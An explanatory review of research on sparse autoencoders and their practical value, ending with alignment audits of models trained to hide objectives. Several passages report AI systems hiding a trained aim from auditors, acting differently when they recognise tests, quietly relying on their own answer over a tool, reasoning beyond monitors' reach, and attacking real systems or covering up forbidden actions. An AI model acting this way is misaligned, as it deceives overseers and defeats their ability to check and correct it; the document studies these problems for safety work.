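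This is an improvement on the earlier SAE scores, but the comparison with LoRA is weak. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench rather than running LoRA on their own topics. Prompting did better on these topics than on the AxBench concepts, probably because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might also have done better on them. They also selected topics for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, so Casper's complaint about streetlights applies. They see steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a feature represents than for running a product.

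Casper had wished that Anthropic would try to make a model unlearn something. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using biology questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Setting features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Changing a single biology feature this way could remove the model's knowledge of the answers to some of the questions, with minimal side effects in other subjects. Unlearning several topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning technique. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve to match fine-tuning.

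The clearest win for SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who wanted to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, switching off SAE features did this better than the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues considered the case somewhat niche, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE is likely to capture in one feature. An engineer could still meet such a case, but would have to know beforehand that one feature was likely to capture the concept.

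### What losing to a probe says about SAEs

Sam Marks, who led the work on gender bias that Casper admired, thought DeepMind drew the wrong conclusion from its probing experiment. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

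Suppose an SAE had flawless features for weapons, poison, fraud and a hundred other kinds of harm, and most of the harmful training requests concerned weapons and poison. A probe limited to two SAE features would use the ones for weapons and poison and miss a request about fraud. A linear probe could add up weak evidence from every direction and might catch that request, in which case it would beat the SAE even though the SAE's features had no defect.

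Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have been content with an SAE that came close to the probe, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that the model had no single concept of harmful intent.

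Marks accepted that the defects counted against SAEs in particular. But he thought that losing to a non-interpretability method should usually lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, and he counted a linear probe as one when researchers use it only as a classifier. He preferred tests in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. His example was the gender-bias work, though he conceded that a simple baseline, deleting gendered words, had since done well on that task too.

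Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his argument does not apply to the probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which had no limit on features and still did worse. A perfect SAE's reconstruction would have lost nothing. SAEs also still fall short by Casper's standard, because an engineer who needs to detect harmful requests will choose the linear probe whichever explanation is correct.

Another reader objected that the test started from a human concept, while the model might use a slightly different one. An SAE that found the model's version would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The reader suggested testing tools on predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, because this would reward them for finding concepts that the model uses.

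### Tests against random controls

Two other studies tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality show whether an SAE has found such concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026, first released in January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They scored each feature automatically by having a language model describe it and checking how well the description predicted when the feature fired. In many settings the scores were similar to those for trained models.

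Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring was at fault. Even a random model represents different tokens differently, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word, and these are the easiest to describe. Anthropic had tried the same control in its 2023 study of a one-layer model and also found many single-word features, but could make little sense of the others. The reply is plausible, but it means that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

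*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer SAE designs, first on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that its SAEs missed some rare concepts.

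The team then trained SAEs on real models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On probing with a few features they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. However, the restricted SAEs were still partly trained. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the encoder could learn freely.

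Neither study compared SAEs with a rival method on a practical task, so they bear on Casper's question only indirectly. They do weaken the argument that SAEs must be useful because they score well on the standard measures. Newer SAE designs have not clearly helped with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

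Most of the negative results on practical tasks come from small Gemma models, and a better SAE on a larger model might do better. But SAEs also had some advantages in these tests. For example, some tests used concepts taken from the SAEs' own labels, and DeepMind's team strongly wanted SAEs to succeed.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they would give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They no longer believed that a little more work would make models easy to interpret, and they suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among others, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. They turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and differences between versions of a model.

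Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) extends this decision into a general programme. The team writes that it spent much of its time in 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they balanced sparsity against reconstruction error, but could not tell what a given improvement in that balance was worth. It learned far more from testing SAEs on probing and unlearning, where they could clearly fail.

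Under the new programme, researchers name a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task" that they can score on today's models. Success on a good proxy would convince them that they had made progress on the original problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering vectors and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

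The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

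Google DeepMind, like Casper, considers it crucial to compare a new method with a baseline, but does not require every project to beat one. A project explaining a behaviour can instead test a prediction that could prove false, for example that a particular small change to the prompt should stop the behaviour. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, puts less weight on such tasks. He finds them useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help while he is still exploring. The DeepMind team thinks his approach suits researchers with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and recommends that most others set themselves a time limit.

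## SAEs for finding problems nobody has specified

In nearly all the tests that SAEs lost, the researchers named a concept and asked each method to detect it, produce it or remove it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this explains the losses, because SAEs are a weak choice for acting on concepts people already know but powerful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. For example, someone asking whether a text mentions dogs has already named the concept, while someone asking which concepts predict that readers will engage with a headline needs a method that returns concepts.

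They explain that an SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so the features cannot hold more information than the activations do. This gives a probe on the activations an advantage. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But probes and prompting are less suited to producing a list of candidate concepts, which a trained SAE provides.

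Peng and colleagues give two positive examples. Movva and others trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, such as a headline) and looked for features that predicted engagement. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to identify which concepts a Claude model represents while it adds numbers or plans a rhyme.

The distinction Peng and colleagues draw has exceptions, although they write that it "cleanly separates" the positive results from the negative ones. SAEs did well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a concept the researchers had specified. An SAE feature also exposed wrong labels in a grammar dataset, a problem nobody had specified, but an ordinary probe flagged mislabelled sentences too.

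The two groups of results also differ in how hard the tests were. The studies of detection and steering compared SAEs with strong alternatives, while the study of rhymes and addition checked its explanations by intervening on the model but included no competing method. SAEs may look better at discovery partly because fewer people have tried to outperform them at it. The headline study did include other methods, but it aimed to understand a collection of texts, not to find a fault in a model. A better test for Casper's purposes is to hide a fault in a model and see whether SAEs help people find it.

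### A gender cue in a classifier

The gender-bias study that Casper praised in May 2024 came close to finding a problem nobody had specified. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their online biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't separate profession from gender, and the classifier came to rely largely on gender. The researchers traced which SAE features most influenced its answers, read the texts that activated each feature, and switched off the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier then judged professions far better on a balanced test set. After retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

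Someone using this method has to know what the classifier is for, but does not have to think of gender beforehand, because they can find it by inspecting the features. In this case, the researchers had built in the bias themselves and knew what to expect.

A simple baseline, deleting gendered words, later did well on this task, but it does not make the method redundant. It helps only someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on gender, and it works because English marks gender with a small set of words. If the classifier had relied on the tone of the biographies, there would have been no obvious words to delete.

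### The auditing game of March 2025

Marks also led the next test, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams, who had to discover what was wrong with it without being told. The researchers call such a search an alignment audit.

The hidden aim concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 by training it on made-up blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described the errors as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, and the model exploited others too. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models give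 them high scores, so this is good evidence that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

At first the model readily admitted that it was trying to get high scores, so the group trained it to hide this goal, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The four teams knew none of this. After a period of open investigation, they were told of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Their access to the model and its data varied. The three teams that could examine a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The successful teams' key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models' errors. They could then read the list in those documents or ask the model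 for everything it knew about the errors.

Several methods that did not involve SAEs found clues. When auditors asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the start of its answer to look like private notes, it sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. The researchers had trained only the assistant to keep the secret, and they also found that when the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user sometimes revealed it.

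The best-performing team used an SAE. One researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the features that activated until finding one that responded to text about reward models' errors. The SAE seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

An ordinary search might also have connected the sentence to the documents, since both were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Anthropic tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same sentence as the query, semantic search found the crucial documents equally well without using the model's activations.

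When the researchers started from a symptom, the model's recipe for a chocolate omelette, semantic search returned only other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward models' errors. By turning these features on and off, the researchers showed that they partly caused the model to include chocolate. This is the study's best evidence for SAEs, because engineers often have a symptom but no theory of its cause. However, the example comes from a follow-up in which the researchers already knew the cause.

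Anthropic concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of four teams. One reader worried that the success depended on the training data and might not extend to a model that had learned a hidden aim through reinforcement learning. One of the researchers agreed that training documents openly discussing such an aim were plausibly important to the success of every technique they had tried.

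Casper responded with "EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". In May 2024 he had asked for SAEs to find a harmful behaviour and fix it, but the auditing teams only had to find one. He told a reader that he counted identifying the problem as 80% of the challenge. He assumed that the features, once found, could be used for steering, but expected real-world developers to fix such a fault with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke the fault.

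If fine-tuning is used to repair a model, an SAE has to prove useful by finding faults that other methods miss or find more slowly. In the study, SAEs tied with semantic search once and won once. The study also partly answered Casper's complaint about the streetlight effect, because the auditing teams had not chosen the fault to suit their tools.

### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to rank auditing tools. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, built 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. The team started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 ×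 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the human auditors. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on each model.

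The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, none of which examined the target model's internals. Each of these tools used a second language model to write varied prompts, ran them on the target model, and gave the agent the results. The most successful tool had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide as an assistant. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

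The SAE tool showed the agent the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, after removing positions where the features seemed to have no common theme. This was a handicap because the chocolate omelette case had required catching the model behaving oddly and looking at the features active at that moment.

The handicap is probably not the whole explanation, because another tool with the same limitation did better. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. It also worked from 50 generic prompts, though at a different layer. It beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours and was one of the two strongest tools that used the model's internals. The oracle may have done better because an agent can use a sentence more easily than a list of features.

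Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not separate useful evidence from noise or turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The poor SAE result may therefore be partly due to Haiku 4.5, and a skilled person or a stronger agent might do better with the same features.

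Auditing was also much easier when the researchers had instilled a behaviour by training the model on documents rather than conversations, and the best tool succeeded on up to 86.6% of runs with document-trained models. The model in Anthropic's auditing game had learned about reward models from documents, so the game probably made auditing look easier than it is.

AuditBench counts against the strong form of Peng and colleagues' argument. The agent did not know which behaviour it was looking for, so this was a discovery task, and SAEs still did worse than methods that needed only the model's text.

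### SAEs and their successors on released models

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a model, those assessing a commercial model may not know whether there is one to find. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, it used SAEs to compare the model early in post-training with the finished version. Some of the features that had grown stronger were for content that seemed fake or suspicious, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

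The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits this case well. SAEs helped the researchers see what had changed in training, but once they knew which concept to suppress, SAEs worked no better than a simple steering vector.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method intended to make this kind of discovery easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) replaced the SAE's list of features with written text. Kantamneni had also co-led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

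A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. The training aims to minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

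This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts written by Claude, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

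An SAE is limited to the features it has, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that someone must work out what those features mean. An NLA can write about anything, but its descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not improve with training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

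They compared the two methods on Claude and found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions. Agreement was hard to measure precisely because the descriptions were often more specific than the features.

NLAs have already helped diagnose real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

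In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The NLA supplied the hypothesis, and SAE features helped to confirm it. This use of SAEs is valuable, but narrower than many people had imagined in 2024.

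The researchers also returned to models' awareness of being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed this, so the team looked at when such descriptions appeared. It found that they were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when the tests were made more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests.

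The team then tried NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game. AI agents with an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than the baselines did. They could succeed without seeing the documents that had taught the model about reward models, whereas the human team without those documents had failed. But the model had still learned its aim from explicit text, so the result does not resolve the concern about aims acquired through reinforcement learning.

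Anthropic continued to research SAEs after this. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary results on a new variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the Anthropic team had historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. This was the ambition behind "Scaling Monosemanticity". Over the previous year, he wrote, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift a year earlier.

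The team now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

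Lindsey also points to actual incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team has put significant effort into investigating them. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of its situation led it to act that way.
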